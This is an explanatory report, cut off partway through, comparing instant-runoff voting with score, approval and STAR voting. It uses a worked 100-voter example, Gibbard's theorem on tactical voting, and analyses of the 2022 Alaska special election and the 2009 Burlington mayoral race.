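# Instant-Runoff Voting versus Score and STAR Voting: Expressive Ballots and Tactical Voting

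## How the three methods count a ballot

Most U.S. elections for a single office, such as mayor, governor or senator, use a choose-one ballot. Each voter marks one name, and the candidate with the most votes wins. This works well with two candidates, but when there are more, similar candidates can split their supporters' votes and lose to a candidate whom most voters would have rejected in a two-way race. Reformers disagree about what should replace this ballot. Some want voters to rank the candidates and support instant-runoff voting (IRV), which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting. Others want voters to score each candidate on a fixed number scale, as people rate films or hotels. Their two main proposals are score voting, which adds up the scores, and STAR voting, which adds them up and then holds a runoff between the top two. Methods whose ballots record ratings, not just an order,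 are called cardinal methods.

A small electorate makes the differences easy to see. Suppose 100 voters choose among three candidates, L, M and R (left, middle and right), and fall into four groups:

| Voters | Ranking | Score for L | Score for M | Score for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | L, M, R | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 36 | R, M, L | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 14 | M, L, R | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 13 | M, R, L | 0 | 5 | 2 |

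A sincere ranking lists the candidates in the voter's true order. Sincere scores rescale how much the voter likes each candidate so that the favorite gets 5 and the least liked gets 0. If u is how much the voter likes a candidate, the score is 5 × (u − lowest u) / (highest u − lowest u), rounded to a whole number. A voter who likes three candidates at 10, 7 and 5 therefore scores them 5, 2 and 0, as does a voter who likes them at 100, 40 and 0. The scores reflect where the middle candidate falls between the other two, but not how much the voter cares about the election as a whole. A tactical ballot departs from the sincere ballot to get a better result.

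### Instant-runoff voting

An IRV count begins with each ballot as one vote for its first choice. If a candidate has more than half the votes, that candidate wins. Otherwise, officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, move those ballots to their next choice still in the race, and check again. Under Alaska's election statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, the count also ends when two candidates remain, and the one with more votes wins. If two candidates tie for last place, the Alaska Division of Elections breaks the tie by lot, which can mean a coin toss or drawing straws.

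In the 100-voter electorate, the first choices are L 37, R 36 and M 27. No candidate has a majority, so M, who has the fewest first choices, is eliminated. Of M's 27 ballots, 14 transfer to L and 13 to R, and L wins by 51 to 49.

All 73 voters who put L or R first ranked M second, but IRV never counts those second choices because L and R both remain until the final round. Critics of IRV use the term "center squeeze" for the elimination of a broadly acceptable candidate who has too few first choices.

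Voters do not have to rank every candidate. A ballot that ranks only an eliminated candidate becomes inactive, or exhausted, and does not count in later rounds, as the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS (2022) explained with an invented contest. This can change the winner. If three of the 14 voters who prefer M and then L had marked only M, R would beat L by 49 to 48 in the final round. R would have a majority of the 97 ballots still in the count, but not of the 100 cast.

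### Score voting and approval voting

Score voting counts ballots in one step, electing the candidate with the highest total score. M gets 2 points from each of 73 voters and 5 from each of the other 27, for a total of 281. L gets 37 × 5 + 14 × 2 = 213, and R gets 36 × 5 + 13 × 2 = 206. M wins easily, although only 27 voters like M best.

Approval voting is score voting with only two scores, 0 and 1. Voters mark as many candidates as they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Each voter therefore has to decide whether to approve of a candidate worth 2 out of 5. In the election simulations in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* (Wolk, Quinn and Ogren, 2023), the simplest voters approve of anyone at least 40% of the way up from the average candidate to the favorite. (Sara Wolk directs the Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR voting.) For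 every voter in the table, the average candidate is worth about 2.3, so the threshold is 3.4 and the second choice falls below it. All 100 voters then approve of their favorite alone, and L wins with 37 marks, as under a choose-one ballot. If all of them approved of their top two instead, M would have 100 marks, L 51 and R 49. Even if M's own supporters marked only M, M would win if 11 of the other 73 voters added a mark for M.

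### STAR voting

STAR stands for Score Then Automatic Runoff. Voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, and the two candidates with the highest total scores become finalists. In the automatic runoff, each ballot counts as one full vote for whichever finalist the voter scored higher, whether the gap is five points or one. The method is a hybrid of scoring and ranking, since the runoff uses only the order of the scores.

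In the 100-voter electorate, the finalists are M (281) and L (213). The 36 voters who rank R first and M's 27 supporters all scored M above L, so M wins the runoff 63 to 37.

STAR Voting Action's *STAR Voting Technical Specifications* (2024), the rulebook of the campaign's advocacy arm, sets rules for unusual ballots and ties. The printed instructions ask voters to give their favorite five stars and their last choice zero or a blank, which is close to the sincere ballot above, but a ballot that ignores these instructions is still valid. Voters may give candidates equal scores. If a ballot gives both finalists the same score, it counts as a vote of no preference, and the official runoff percentages leave it out. STAR's majority, like IRV's, is therefore a majority of the ballots that show a preference between the finalists. A tie in the scoring round goes to the candidate whom more voters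 scored higher, and a tie in the runoff goes to the finalist with more stars. If the candidates are tied on both measures, the winner of the tie is chosen at random.

M would also beat L by 63 to 37 and R by 64 to 36 in one-on-one contests. A candidate who would beat every other candidate one on one is called the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied such contests. There may be no Condorcet winner, because one majority can prefer A to B while another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. None of the three methods tests for a Condorcet winner. With sincere ballots, though, a Condorcet winner who reaches the last two will win under IRV, and will win under STAR as long as the scale is fine enough for voters to score the two finalists differently. The two methods choose finalists differently, IRV by counting first choices, which left L and R, and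 STAR by adding scores, which left M and L.

The three methods also differ in what a polling place can report on election night. Under score voting, it reports one total per candidate. Under STAR, as the specifications describe, it also reports a table showing how many ballots prefer each candidate to each other candidate. With n candidates, the totals and table together contain n² numbers, or 25 for a field of five, and officials can add up reports from different places in any order. IRV has no comparably short report, because nobody knows which later choices matter until the first elimination, which depends on every ballot. The simplest complete report gives the number of ballots with each distinct ranking, and five candidates allow up to 205 rankings. Wolk and colleagues count the need to centralize the count against IRV, though this administrative burden has no bearing on who ought to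 win.

### Why no method makes tactics pointless

Under each of the three methods, some group among the 100 voters could get a result it prefers by casting tactical ballots. Other voting methods share this weakness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) that with three or more possible winners, no deterministic method (one that leaves nothing to chance) always gives every voter a ballot that is best however the others vote, unless a single voter dictates the result.

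Gibbard's theorem covers score ballots as well as rankings, although supporters of scoring sometimes treat results of this kind as a problem for rankings only. Vlek (2009) presents the proof in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*. Gibbard starts from a game form, which is any rule g that takes one action from each of n players and returns an outcome, g(s₁, …, sₙ) = x. The action can be a ranking or a row of scores from 0 to 5. An action is dominant for a player if, whatever the others do, it serves that player's preferences at least as well as any other action would. A game form is straightforward if every player has a dominant action for every preference order that player might hold. Gibbard proves that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a player who can bring about any of the outcomes no matter what the others do.

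The proof uses the economist Kenneth Arrow's result that any rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking must have a dictator if it respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options only by how voters compare that pair. Gibbard starts with a straightforward game form and has every player use a dominant action, which gives a rule that picks an outcome from the players' preference orders. To compare two options x and y, he moves both to the top of every voter's order, keeps their relative position, and sees which one the rule picks. Together, these comparisons form a group ranking that meets Arrow's other conditions, so it must have a dictator, who is also a dictator of the original game form.

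An example with scores illustrates the theorem. Suppose a voter's sincere ballot is A 5, B 2, C 0, and that before it is counted B leads A by four points, with C far behind. The sincere ballot closes the gap by only three points and B wins, while a ballot of 5, 0, 0 elects A. Now suppose that C leads B by three points, with A far behind. The sincere ballot and 5, 0, 0 both leave C the winner, but 5, 5, 0 elects B. The ballot must put A five points above B to elect A in the first case, and B at least four points above C to elect B in the second. No ballot on a scale of 0 to 5 does both, so the voter's best ballot depends on how everyone else votes.

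A game form in Gibbard's set-up does not specify which action is honest. Identifying manipulation therefore requires an added rule that matches each set of preferences to its honest ballot. The rule is obvious for rankings, but for scores it is a convention. This report treats a score ballot as honest if the scores are stretched to fill the scale, and people who use a different convention will disagree about which score ballots are tactical.

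The theorem also doesn't establish how often voters can manipulate an election. As Vlek points out, it means that nobody can guarantee that voters will never be in a position to manipulate, not that they always are. Nor does it cover lotteries, which Gibbard took up in a later paper. If officials drew one ballot at random and elected its first choice, no voter would have a reason to misstate a preference, though few people would want to be governed that way. For practical purposes, the comparison between IRV, score voting and STAR depends on how often a tactical ballot helps the voter under each method, how much it helps, and what the voter has to know to cast it.

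### Where the methods come from and who uses them

IRV is the oldest of the three methods. The American architect William Robert Ware adapted it around 1870 from a ranked method for electing several members at once, and Australia has used it to elect its House of Representatives since 1918. Skinner's (2026) survey of US state laws, *Map shows where each state stands on ranked choice voting*, was published five days before the November 2026 elections. It lists three states that use IRV in at least some statewide contests (Alaska, Maine and Hawaii), 13 more that allow it in some localities or certain elections, and 19 that ban it, including Florida, Ohio, Missouri and Tennessee.

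Maine uses IRV for only some elections because of how the method counts votes. The state's constitution gives certain offices to the candidate with a plurality, meaning the most votes, and in 2017 the Maine Supreme Judicial Court advised that IRV conflicts with this. Wolk and colleagues write that IRV was found unconstitutional in Maine, which is too broad, because the state still uses it for party primaries and elections to Congress.

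In 2024, Oregon voters rejected a measure to adopt IRV for federal and statewide races, and voters in Colorado, Idaho and Nevada rejected measures that combined it with open primaries. Alaska had adopted IRV and a nonpartisan top-four primary in 2020. Lopez (2026), in *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries*, reported for NPR that a repeal failed narrowly there in 2024 and a second attempt failed in November 2026. The second margin was wider. Percival (2026), in *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election*, gave the unofficial count of November 13 as 53.52% against repeal and 46.48% for it. Alaska's new governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, won with 50.81% of first choices, so that race had no second round. Bailey (2026), in *Are Happy Days Here Again for Electoral Reform?*, a commentary for Independent Voter News, argued that Democratic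 victories in 2026 may have reopened opportunities for ranked ballots, provided that reformers organize patiently from the ground up.

Cardinal methods have a much thinner public record. The political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn made the academic case for approval voting in 1978, and from 2000 the mathematician Warren Smith promoted score voting under the name range voting. Approval voting is the only cardinal method that American cities have adopted. Fargo, North Dakota, chose it by ballot initiative in 2018. Gall (2025), in *Fargo's odd voting system banned by North Dakota Legislature*, reports that the city used it in three elections and that winners went from about 17% of the vote in 2018 to about 45% support in 2024. Some of that rise is arithmetic, since letting voters mark several names raises everyone's percentage. Fargo's use of the method ended in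 April 2025, when the governor signed North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), which prohibits both approval voting and ranked-choice voting. St. Louis, Missouri, is the remaining city. Its voters approve any number of candidates in a nonpartisan primary, and the top two meet in a second election. The city chose its mayoral finalists this way in 2021 and 2025.

The St. Louis system and STAR both descend from the Unified Primary, according to the Equal Vote Coalition's *Origin Story*. Mark Frohnmayer and others in Oregon tried to put the Unified Primary before the state's voters in 2014 but did not collect enough signatures. That October, after a conference at the University of Oregon, reformers devised STAR. The coalition has campaigned for STAR and openly against IRV ever since.

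STAR has not yet won an important public vote. Lane County, Oregon, rejected it in 2018, with 52% voting no, as Willamette Week reported. In May 2024 voters in Eugene, in the same county, rejected a measure that would have applied it to elections for the mayor, city council and utility board from 2026 (Hernandez, 2024, *Electoral changes could be coming to Eugene with 'STAR Voting'*). The Equal Vote Coalition, which campaigns for STAR, blames "a coordinated campaign of lies and misinformation" in its *2025 Blog Posts*. As of December 2026, neither STAR nor score voting on a scale of more than two points appears to have been used to fill a public office anywhere. Researchers can study IRV using real ballots from thousands of contests, but for STAR and score voting they have to rely mostly on simulations, surveys and private elections.

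## The case for scoring: what a ranking leaves out

Supporters of scoring complain that a strict ranking cannot record a tie or the size of the gap between two candidates, and that IRV ignores many of the preferences voters do record. A better way of counting ranked ballots could address the second complaint without scores, so evidence for one complaint is not always evidence for the other.

The Equal Vote Coalition's *Traditional Ranked Choice or Version 2.0?* illustrates the first complaint with three opinions that all produce the ranking A, B, C. One voter thinks A is awesome, B is mediocre and C is "the devil incarnate". Another thinks all three are awesome, with only small differences. A third thinks A is above average, B is mediocre, and C is mediocre and dishonest. Wolk and colleagues write that a second choice on a strict ranking could be as good as the favorite or almost as bad as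 the last choice. A voter who likes A and B equally still has to put one of them first.

Warren Smith had already made a more ambitious case for scores. In *Range voting*, Smith (2000) let voters give each candidate any number from −1 to +1, and offered theorems to show that this was the best of a broad class of methods that add up votes. *Thomas Smith illustrates the advantages of the ability of Range Voters*, a page on Warren Smith's website, describes an election in which a method that gives points for each place in the ranking disagrees with one that looks for the Condorcet winner. According to the page, either answer could be right, depending on how strongly the voters feel, and neither method collects that information.

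Some writers also value expression for its own sake, and think a more expressive ballot is worth having even if it rarely changes who wins. *The Right to Expressive Voting Methods* (Vandamme, 2023) starts from the frustration of voters whose ballot does not let them convey their real preferences or the nuances in them.

### Counting the possible ballots

With three candidates, an IRV voter can cast ten ballots that differ in effect: six full rankings, three bullet votes (ballots that support only one candidate) and a blank. Ranking two of the three candidates has the same effect as ranking all three, because the unranked candidate is last either way.

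A voter scoring three candidates from 0 to 5 can mark the ballot in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. Many of these have the same effect, because adding the same number to every score leaves the gaps between candidates unchanged. For example, 5, 3, 1 has the same effect as 4, 2, 0. Counting only ballots whose lowest score is zero removes these duplicates. Since 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 markings contain no zero, 216 − 125 = 91 remain.

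| Opinion of the three candidates | Possible orders | IRV ballots | 0–5 ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three in strict order | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| One favorite, the other two level | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Two level at the top, one below | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| No preference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10 | 91 |

The table shows that a strict ranking can't express ties or strength of preference. IRV has no ballot for a voter with two equal favorites, and it has one ballot for each strict order, while score voting has ten.

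In practice, voters who follow STAR's instructions give their favorite 5 and their last choice 0, which leaves them 30 of the 91 ballots to choose from. Stretching the scores to fill the scale also hides how much a voter cares about the result, which is one of the differences the Equal Vote Coalition wants to record.

*Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting*, on the range voting campaign's website, argues that more information in each vote should give voters better results, but acknowledges that "strategic" voters would usually give only the top and bottom scores. With three candidates, such voters have seven different ballots to choose from, compared with ten under IRV, and none of the seven puts all three candidates in order. Score voting therefore collects more information than IRV only if enough voters use the middle of the scale.

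A 0-to-5 ballot also has too few scores for a large field. With six candidates, a voter who gives each a different score must use every score once and cannot show bigger or smaller gaps. With seven, at least two candidates must share a score, and if those two reach STAR's runoff, the ballot counts for neither. A ranked ballot with enough ranks can express all 5,040 strict orders of seven candidates, but many American ballots have too few ranks. Minneapolis allows three and New York City five.

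The STAR Voting campaign says on its website that a scale with more than six levels would add little. Wolk and colleagues report that early simulations showed clear gains up to the 0–5 scale and diminishing returns beyond it. They also cite psychological research in which the reliability of ratings levels off at about six or seven options.

### The preferences that IRV does not use

FairVote, the leading American organization campaigning for IRV, finds that a median of 68% of voters in IRV elections rank more than one candidate. But the count uses a voter's second choice only if their first choice has been eliminated and their second is still in the race.

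Ignoring second choices hurts centrist candidates most, which is how Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, explains the center squeeze. A centrist tends to be the second choice of voters on both wings, while a candidate on the left gets few second choices from the right, and vice versa. The distortion arises before the final round, because once two candidates remain, a ballot that ranks them fourth and fifth counts as a full vote for the one ranked fourth. A centrist who gets that far therefore receives all of this lower-ranked support.

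The best-known recent example is Alaska's special election of August 16, 2022, for the U.S. House seat of Don Young, who had died in office. It was the state's first statewide election under IRV. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, used the state's record of individual ballots to work out how voters had ranked them:

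| First choice | No second choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | 11,290 | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 21,272 | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 23,747 | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 75,799 |

Begich had the fewest first choices, 28.5%, and was eliminated first. Half of his ballots went to Palin, 29% to Peltola, and the rest were exhausted. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 votes to 86,026.

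The count never used the second choices of Palin's and Peltola's supporters, which made up 89,753 of the 132,273 second choices marked, or about two-thirds. Of these, 81,456 were for Begich. In head-to-head counts of every ballot showing a preference between the two candidates, Begich would have beaten Palin with 61.4% and Peltola with 52.5%, making him the Condorcet winner. Palin would have lost to either opponent. Graham-Squire and McCune's *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) therefore describes Palin as a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changed the winner.

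The 52.5% leaves out the 21,272 people who ranked only Palin and so gave no preference between Begich and Peltola. Begich's support against Peltola was 46.6% of all 188,582 ballots, also short of a majority. Still, the missing preferences are unlikely to have changed that result, because Peltola would have needed about 70% of them, and the Palin voters who did mark a second choice chose Begich by nine to one.

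### Alaska under approval voting and STAR

Clelland also asked who would have won with other types of ballots. The answer depends on assumptions, because rankings do not show how much voters liked their second choices.

For approval voting, Clelland assumes that the 56,309 people who ranked one candidate would approve of only that candidate. The others would approve of their first choice, reject their last, and might approve of their second. Begich could then receive from 53,810 to 135,266 approvals, Palin from 58,973 to 90,671, and Peltola from 75,799 to 94,918. Any of the three could win within these ranges, though Palin would need Begich's voters to approve of her without her own voters doing the same for him.

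The simplest version assumes that, among voters who marked a second choice, the same share in every group approves of it. Begich overtakes Peltola once that share passes about 35%. Clelland puts the threshold at about 1.36 approvals per ballot, which is higher than the 1.1 or 1.2 that St. Louis voters averaged in six council races with three candidates. From this and the record in Fargo, Clelland concludes that Peltola would probably still have won.

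But 1.36 is too high for that comparison because it leaves out the people who ranked only one candidate. The threshold is about 1.25 when averaged over all the ballots, as in St. Louis. Peltola is still the more likely winner, but by a smaller margin than Clelland's figure suggests.

For STAR, Clelland assumes that voters give their first choice 5 stars and their last choice 0. Voters who marked a second choice give that candidate 1 to 4 stars, because their full ranking counts in the runoff only if the three scores differ. Begich would win any runoff, so he could lose only by finishing third in the scoring round. If the voters who ranked him second gave him an average of 1.88 stars, he would certainly reach the runoff, however other voters scored their second choices. If every group gave its second choices the same score, even one star would be enough. Clelland concludes that Begich would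 "almost certainly" have won.

That conclusion depends heavily on the one-star minimum. Some Palin supporters who ranked a second choice under IRV might have scored only Palin under STAR, leaving them no say in a runoff between Begich and Peltola. By the figures in the table, Peltola would have won that runoff if about 28% of those supporters had scored only Palin. STAR gives them a good reason to score a second choice, since a single star is worth a full vote in the runoff.

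Under score voting without a runoff, Begich would have needed an average of about 1.8 stars from voters who ranked him second to pass Peltola, the same 35% of full support he would have needed under approval voting. He would have needed much less under STAR, because he only had to finish second in the scoring round. Most of his advantage under STAR therefore comes from the runoff, which uses only the order of the candidates on each ballot, and not from the finer information in the scores.

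### Burlington, 2009

The other standard example is the March 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Five candidates ran, and the last three were Bob Kiss, the Progressive incumbent; Andy Montroll, a Democrat; and Kurt Wright, a Republican. At that stage Wright had 3,294 votes, Kiss 2,981 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss then beat Wright by 4,313 to 4,061. Bristow-Johnson compiled these figures from the city's public files.

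Montroll would have beaten either of them in a final, Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664. The largest group of Wright's supporters, 1,510 voters, had Montroll second and liked Kiss least, but their second choices never counted, and Wright lost the final to Kiss.

Gierzynski, Hamilton and Smith (2009) published an analysis on Smith's range voting website within weeks of the Burlington election, which became a main example in the case for scoring. The Equal Vote Coalition's *What the heck happened in Burlington?* quotes IRV's defenders as writing soon afterward that the method "clearly worked as intended". They had a point when IRV is compared with the choose-one ballot, under which Wright would have won despite losing to both Kiss and Montroll one on one. IRV instead elected Kiss, the second-best of the three by that standard.

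Burlington repealed IRV the next year. Sightline, a think tank that defends IRV's record in the city, reports that voters decided by 64% to 34% in March 2021 to bring it back for city council elections. Campaigners for other methods often leave out this later vote.

### How often IRV misses the Condorcet winner

Supporters of IRV reply that these failures are rare. In *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune (2023) gathered ballot data from 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. They excluded elections with a first-choice majority because IRV always elects the Condorcet winner in those. A 2021 Minneapolis council race had no Condorcet winner. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of the other 181 elections and missed only in Burlington and Alaska, a failure rate of 1.1%. They estimate that at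 least 100 more American IRV elections ended in the first round, and including those would lower the rate further.

Later data have not added to the list. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) covers 421 American elections from 2004 to 2023 and finds a Condorcet winner in 419. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines 538 ranked elections, 510 of them for public office between 2004 and 2024, and finds a Condorcet winner in all but the Minneapolis race and a 2022 school board contest in Oakland, California. Burlington and Alaska are the only cases it discusses in which IRV passed over a Condorcet winner. If those are the only two in its data, the failure rate is about 0.4%.

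*Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) considers several other definitions of a weak candidate and finds that it is usually uncommon for IRV to elect one, especially in real elections.

IRV's low average failure rate is weak evidence of how it performs in contests where the choice of method matters. FairVote's *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far* explains IRV's good record partly by noting that most single-winner elections are not very close. The Equal Vote Coalition's *A Renaissance in Voting Reform* uses the same point against IRV, arguing that any method gets an easy contest right. Both failures came in races with three strong candidates. The failure rate in such races must be higher than 1.1%, but there have been too few of them to show how much higher. Graham-Squire and McCune themselves warn that one failure can have large consequences, and note that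 Maine uses IRV to award its presidential electors.

Even so, a method that always elected the Condorcet winner would have changed the result in only about one in 90 of the contested elections that Graham-Squire and McCune studied. Supporters of scoring can answer that the Condorcet winner is not always the best choice. In *STAR Voting and Ranked Choice*, the Equal Vote Coalition says that when STAR passes over a Condorcet winner, the extra information in the scores gives good reasons for the result. Real IRV ballots contain no scores, so they can't be used to test this claim.

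The coalition thus holds IRV to a standard that it does not always accept for its own method. FairVote's *Why the Condorcet criterion is less important than it seems* points out that approval and range voting can also miss a Condorcet winner. Clelland's approval voting reconstruction, in which Peltola probably wins again, is an example.

### Counting rankings differently

The evidence from Alaska and Burlington also complicates the case for scores, because Clelland and Bristow-Johnson identified the Condorcet winners from ranked ballots alone. Voters had recorded all the necessary preferences, but IRV's count did not use them all.

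Bristow-Johnson concludes that the fault lies in the count, not the ranked ballot. He proposes a small change called Bottom Two Runoff. Each round compares the two candidates with the fewest votes, using every ballot that ranks one above the other, and eliminates the loser. A Condorcet winner cannot lose such a pairing. In the 100-voter electorate of the previous section, M and R have the fewest first choices, but M beats R by 64 to 36 and survives. M then beats L by 63 to 37.

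In *Condorcet Voting* (2025), the legal scholar Foley and the economist Maskin also keep the ranked ballot, and argue that electing the Condorcet winner respects majorities and favors compromise more than IRV does. The Equal Vote Coalition itself recommends a ranked method, Ranked Robin, over IRV. None of these changes would record how strongly a voter prefers one candidate to another, but they would address most of what went wrong in Alaska and Burlington.

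Ranked ballots can also let voters give several candidates the same rank. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (Delemazure and Peters, 2024) describes a rule for such ballots called Approval-IRV. In each round, a ballot counts as one full vote for each of its highest-ranked remaining candidates. The candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and the count repeats until one is left.

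Suppose ten of L's 37 supporters in the 100-voter electorate like M just as much. On a standard IRV ballot they can rank only one first, and if they choose L, M is eliminated. Under Approval-IRV they rank both first. The count is then L 37, M 37 and R 36, so R is eliminated. R's ballots pass to M, who beats L by 73 to 37. The totals exceed 100 because ten ballots count for both L and M, and so do not affect the gap between them.

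An older rule, Split-IRV, divides one vote among the tied candidates, so that each of two joint favorites gets half. This seems closer to one vote per person, but Delemazure and Peters show that it has worse properties. In their five-voter example, it begins by eliminating the candidate whom Approval-IRV elects. They prove that, among rules that repeatedly drop the candidate with the lowest score, only Approval-IRV has both of two properties associated with IRV:

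- Adding near-copies of a candidate, whom every voter ranks next to the original, does not change the result except perhaps by electing a copy in place of the original.
- If a majority of voters all put the same candidate in their top rank, alone or tied, the winner is someone whom at least one of those voters put in the top rank.

For three candidates, allowing ties raises the number of different ballots from 10 to 13, one for every possible order in the table above. These ballots still don't record the size of the gaps between candidates, and Delemazure and Peters acknowledge that Approval-IRV can still fail to elect a Condorcet winner. But it might have elected Begich, because Palin would have been eliminated first if 5,164 of the 34,049 people who ranked her first and Begich second had ranked the two equally.

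Nobody knows how many voters would use ties if the rules allowed them. In San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election, Delemazure and Peters found 899 ballots, or 0.4%, that they could read as rankings with ties. That probably understates the demand, since voters had no reason to mark ties that would not count.

### The Equality Criterion

The scoring campaign's other argument concerns fairness between voters. Wolk and colleagues' Equality Criterion requires that every ballot have an opposite, with all its preferences reversed, such that casting the two together never changes the result, whatever the other ballots are. In symbols, if R is the result and b′ is the opposite of b, then R(b₁, …, bₙ, b, b′) = R(b₁, …, bₙ).

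Score ballots meet this test. A ballot that scores three candidates 0, 3, 5 cancels one that scores them 5, 2, 0, because together they give each candidate five points and leave the gaps between totals unchanged. The two ballots also cancel in STAR's runoff, where the two voters always support opposite finalists.

IRV fails, as the 100-voter electorate shows. Under the criterion, removing ten of the voters who rank L, M, R and ten who rank R, M, L should not change the result, because the two rankings are exact opposites. First choices among the other 80 voters are L 27, M 27 and R 26. R is eliminated, R's ballots pass to M, and M beats L by 53 to 27. With all 100 voters, M has the fewest first choices and is eliminated, so L wins. Each opposing pair adds a vote to L and a vote to R but none to M, although both voters prefer M to the candidate they like least.

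The Equal Vote Coalition concludes that IRV violates the principle of one person, one vote. In support, Wolk and colleagues cite *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), in which the Supreme Court required votes to have equal weight as nearly as practicable. But that case was about congressional districts with unequal populations, and IRV treats any two voters the same if they cast the same ballot. The criterion is a stricter standard of equality, and a person could reasonably want it without thinking the Constitution requires it.

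Wolk and colleagues also say that the criterion protects a majority party that runs several candidates. If 51% of voters support one party and 49% another, the majority can always give all its candidates full support and be sure of winning. IRV gives a similar guarantee, although it fails the criterion. If 51% of voters rank all of one party's candidates above everyone else, their ballots keep passing to whichever of those candidates remain, and the last one has a majority. (A limit on the number of ranks can break this guarantee.)

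Alaska's Republicans did not vote like the 51% party in the example. Begich and Palin together had 59.8% of first choices, but half of Begich's supporters gave their next vote to Peltola or to nobody. IRV's weakness in that election was its treatment of a candidate with support across party lines, which the example does not show.

The criterion does not require scores either. Wolk and colleagues say that a ranked method that compares candidates in pairs also passes. Bristow-Johnson argues for such methods from a different idea of equal votes, that a mild preference for A over B should count as much as a passionate one. Score voting fails that test because a ballot giving A 5 and B 4 adds one point to A's margin over B, while a ballot giving A 0 and B 5 subtracts five. STAR passes it in the runoff but not in the scoring round that chooses the finalists.

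## The case for ranking: later-no-harm, majorities and uneven graders

People who prefer rankings can accept that scores hold more information, but they object that scoring honestly is risky for voters in a contested election and that one voter's 3 may not mean the same as another's. Penrose and Richie (2017) made this case for FairVote in December, eleven months before Lane County, Oregon, voted on STAR. They thought ratings suitable for some Olympic events and for informal decisions, but doubted that ratings would work in elections for public office, where voters have a real stake in the result and usually a clear favorite.

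They also objected that STAR had no history. Governments filled single offices by choose-one voting, runoffs or ranked ballots, and they found only one exception, a points system for two reserved seats in Slovenia. The Equal Vote Coalition's *Our take on FairVote's position regarding STAR Voting* replies that only public elections can supply the missing data. FairVote later softened its statement, which now takes no side on STAR ballot measures and encourages private associations to try the method first. The Equal Vote Coalition answers that private associations lack the serious campaigns that FairVote says a proper test needs. That is a fair point, but it leaves both sides arguing mainly from how the methods work.

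### A lower choice cannot hurt a higher one

The property FairVote relies on most is later-no-harm, which means that supporting further candidates can never hurt one already marked higher. It comes from the mathematician Douglas Woodall. Woodall (1994), in *Properties of Preferential Election Rules*, counts a candidate as harmed if a change in the ballots lowers that candidate's probability of winning, a definition that also covers ties broken by lot. Take a ballot b that ranks candidates c₁ to cₖ and leaves the rest blank, and let b′ be the same ballot with one more candidate added at the end. A method satisfies later-no-harm if, for every candidate cᵢ on b and whatever the other ballots are,

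P(cᵢ wins with b′) ≥ P(cᵢ wins with b).

IRV satisfies this because officials count a lower choice only after every higher choice on that ballot has been eliminated. Until then b and b′ have the same effect, so any of c₁ to cₖ who would win with b also wins with b′. Once the count reaches the added name, all the candidates above it have already lost, so it can neither harm nor help them.

In the 100-voter electorate from the first section, L beats R by 51 to 49 under IRV whether or not L's 37 supporters mark M second. Under score voting, those supporters honestly give M two points each, 74 in all, and M wins with 281 to L's 213. If they had given M nothing, L would have won with 213 to M's 207 and R's 206.

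STAR's runoff reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Even with zeros from L's supporters, M would finish one point ahead of R, reach the runoff and win. But if two of R's supporters had given M one point instead of two, zeros from L's supporters would leave M with 205 points, behind R, and L would win the runoff by 51 to 49. With honest scores from L's supporters, M would reach the runoff and beat L. The Equal Vote Coalition maintains that supporting a second candidate under STAR can harm a favorite only if the favorite "had little chance of winning in the first place", but in this example L would have led the scoring round and won if its supporters had given M zeros.

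Penrose and Richie expect voters who see this risk to support only one candidate, which would bring back something close to choose-one voting. They also think it unfair that voters who understand the method would have an advantage over those who just follow the ballot's instructions. Under IRV, they argue, people who follow the instructions almost certainly vote as fully informed voters would. Wolk and colleagues, who prefer STAR, acknowledge that later-no-harm also lets candidates encourage their supporters to rank others at no risk to themselves.

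Even with this guarantee, some voters rank only one candidate. In Alaska's 2022 special election, about 30% of voters marked no second choice, though marking one could not have hurt their favorite. Some may have disliked the other candidates equally, and others may not have known or believed that marking a second choice was safe.

### What the guarantee costs

The IRV rule that keeps a second choice from hurting a first choice also leaves many second choices uncounted. In Alaska, Palin's voters could not hurt her by ranking Begich second, but they could not help him either. Woodall describes a difference in philosophy between IRV, which is meant to keep votes near the tops of the ballots, and methods designed to elect the Condorcet winner, which give every preference equal weight from the start. He reports that the philosopher Michael Dummett called later-no-harm "quite unreasonable".

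*Later no harm*, a page on Warren Smith's range voting website that is openly hostile to FairVote, explains why someone might object to the criterion. If many of Joe's supporters name Mary as their second choice, that is evidence that Mary would be a good winner. That evidence should sometimes be enough to elect Mary instead of Joe, but later-no-harm never allows this.

This cost is not peculiar to IRV. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, showed that Condorcet's principle, which requires electing the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, conflicts with many other attractive properties. Later-no-harm is one of them. An election with 90 voters shows why:

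| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
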